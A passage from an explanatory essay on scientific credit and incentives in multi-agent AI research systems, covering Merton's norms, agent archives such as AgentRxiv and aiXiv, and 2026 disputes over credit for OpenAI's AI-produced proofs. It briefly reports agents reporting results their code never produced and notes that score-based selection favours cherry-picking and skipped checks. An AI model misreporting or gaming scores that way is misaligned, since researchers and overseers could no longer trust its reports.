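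The problems caused by competition for credit among human scientists can return once a score determines which agents get computing time or which behaviour training reinforces. Counting positive results rewards agents that run many variants and report the best, while counting finished papers rewards agents that skip checks. Replication will stay rare if reviewers mark it down for lack of novelty, as human journals have done. This can happen even if no agent cares about status, because selection by score is enough to favour these behaviours.

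A score also lacks some of the safeguards of reputation. A scientist's reputation builds over years from the opinions of many people and can collapse if a famous result fails. A reviewer agent usually gives its score within minutes and never revises it. Designers could restore some of the delay by withholding part of an agent's score until another agent has tested the result, and deducting points if the result fails. The agent, or at least its record, would have to persist long enough for the deduction to matter.

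Research City comes closest to this, since its "skeptic" agents can win grants for replications. This addresses Romero's objection more directly than human science usually does, but competing for grants and reputation also gives the agents some of the same incentives as human scientists.

### Merton's norms in a population of agents

A designer can build some of Merton's norms into the software, while others depend on the people and companies that run it.

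**Universalism** means judging claims by impersonal standards. The program can hide which agent wrote a hypothesis, but that doesn't stop a judge from giving higher ratings to text that resembles its own, as some models do. If the system's memory records which agents have done well, reputation could also affect the judging, so a designer has to decide whether reviewers may see those records.

An agent with no career or salary may still lack **disinterestedness**, because one that has learned to seek high grades has something like a motive. If its reviewer is the only one who reads its work, it also escapes the expert scrutiny that Merton relied on. The company that runs the agent has commercial interests too, and these could affect which results are announced, whether agents or people make the choice.

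Of the norms of science, designers have copied organised scepticism most eagerly, by building critic, falsifier and reviewer agents. Designers can require these agents to criticise every claim, which human scientists never manage to do. But critics that share blind spots will leave the same claims unchallenged unless they can run their own experiments.

**Communism**, the sharing of results, is the easiest norm for agents to follow. They don't need the promise of credit to share, because the software can publish whatever they find. But agents that read every result as it appears may all abandon a slow approach too soon, which may reduce the variety of research. Letting groups work separately before they exchange insights, as OpenAI did, is one way to limit this.

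### Archives for agents

Several developers have built shared archives so that agents can use one another's papers. AgentRxiv, from 2025, is a preprint server for automated laboratories. Its developers, Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor, had agents look for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve mathematics test problems. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2% when a laboratory could build on its own earlier papers, a larger gain than agents made without them. When three laboratories shared their papers, accuracy reached 79.8%.

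The experiment supports the idea that a record of earlier work helps agents make progress. The evidence for sharing between laboratories is weaker, because three laboratories also make more attempts than one, and the extra gain was only 1.6 percentage points. The developers also found that agents sometimes reported results that their code had not produced. A paper with such results can mislead every laboratory that reads it in a shared archive, so an archive needs checks before publication more than a single laboratory does.

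aiXiv, also from 2025, adds such a step. It accepts proposals and papers from both people and agents, has language models review them, and lets the authors revise and resubmit. In its developers' tests, model reviewers usually preferred the revised versions. That is encouraging, but it has the weakness of any revision loop that a language model judges.

OmniScientist, whose evaluation platform lets human experts vote on research outputs, goes further in copying the institutions around research. Its designers argue that earlier AI scientist systems neglected collaboration and the attribution of contributions. Their system organises knowledge around citation networks and includes a protocol for joint work between agents and people. The citation networks could show where an idea came from even if no agent cares about recognition. Attribution still matters to the people whose papers the agents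 read, and an agent that combines their ideas can lose track of whose they were.

### Credit for the people whose work the agents use

The clearest official finding of inadequate credit concerns a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that the quantum version of the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the proof passed the committee's tests but that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". They do not identify that work.

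The committee also found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A proof checker could not have found either problem. The members had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

The committee had held back OpenAI's material while checking it, which caused controversy. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay so that readers receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they think physicists should set such a policy through open discussion, and until then they will release submissions immediately, marked as unassessed. Readers may therefore see a claim well before anyone has checked who deserves credit for it.

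Mathematicians had already complained about ten AI-generated results that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University accused the company of effectively plagiarising his work. A proof about packing balls in 1,000 or more dimensions depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, but presented it as new.

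Another of the ten results answered a long-standing question in group theory. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues found that its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity, which had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI corrected that wording. It told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper.

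These cases take a reader more work to check than an ordinary missing citation. The paper on the ten results was nearly 250 pages long, and the model's work had cost about $2,000 in all. Specialists then spent days tracing ideas back to their sources. A reviewer agent that searches the literature could do some of this tracing before release, which would be a better use of it than guessing whether a hypothesis will succeed. But an idea may appear in different notation or in another field, and someone who knows the earlier work is more likely than the agent to recognise it.

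#### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The dispute over Navier–Stokes is about both ideas and data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on related equations for about a year. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that neither employer officially backed the collaboration and that Buckmaster and Alpöge used several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's work on how an outside force can make a fluid's motion break down.

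OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force. Scientific American credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with developing the approach, and Córdoba told the magazine that they were "a little bit in shock". Buckmaster has said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for this body of work.

OpenAI began its effort on 1 September 2026 after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even such a vague rumour is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth many agents' time. In Kitcher's terms, it raises the estimated chance of success. Under the priority rule, the people whose progress started the rumour get no credit for giving others this information.

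Buckmaster's more serious question was whether OpenAI's model had learned from his unpublished drafts, which he and Alpöge had been putting into Codex throughout the project. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he says OpenAI employees told him that the model did not look up user data, but that they did not answer when he asked about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone.

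OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release and had not accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it went further, telling The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

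Two months covers the most important period, since Buckmaster dates the main results to 15 August, but the whole project lasted about a year. No outsider has published an examination of the training data that would settle the matter. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly. For example, its agents proved that a breakdown can occur in the Euler equations without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved that a breakdown can occur with an outside force. That is evidence against copying a finished proof, but a model could still have learned a general strategy.

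OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and says it offered to acknowledge this in a joint announcement. It does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. The Pioneer reports that the participants' accounts of their private conversations differ. Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic.

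The race also produced the haste that critics of the priority rule describe, though among the people and companies using the agents rather than the agents themselves. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler proof before making it readable, which Buckmaster regretted and blamed on outside pressure.

#### Who the author is

Mathematicians haven't settled who should get credit when a model finds a proof. The Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as its author, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper also acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several mathematicians declined to sign a declaration on AI and mathematics because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author.

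Listing the model as author might describe the work honestly, but it would make credit less useful for holding someone answerable, because a model can't lose its standing over a missing citation. A company listed as author can correct the paper and suffer for any mistakes in it, though the researchers who decided what to release may not.

Some mathematicians object to how the companies choose problems as well as to the citations. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accuses OpenAI of disregarding the norms of research. It complains that OpenAI published another set of solutions after an advisory group on mathematics and AI had said that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. A ban like the one the group wanted would protect people who have spent years on a problem, but it would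 also delay correct answers that others could use.

A few days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics. It could, for example, make researchers more secretive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central question as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools for unpublished work. A mathematician who doubts that this is safe may keep drafts away from the tools and may tell fewer colleagues about early progress. Credit would then still reward publishing finished work, but it would discourage the informal sharing that helps other people before publication.
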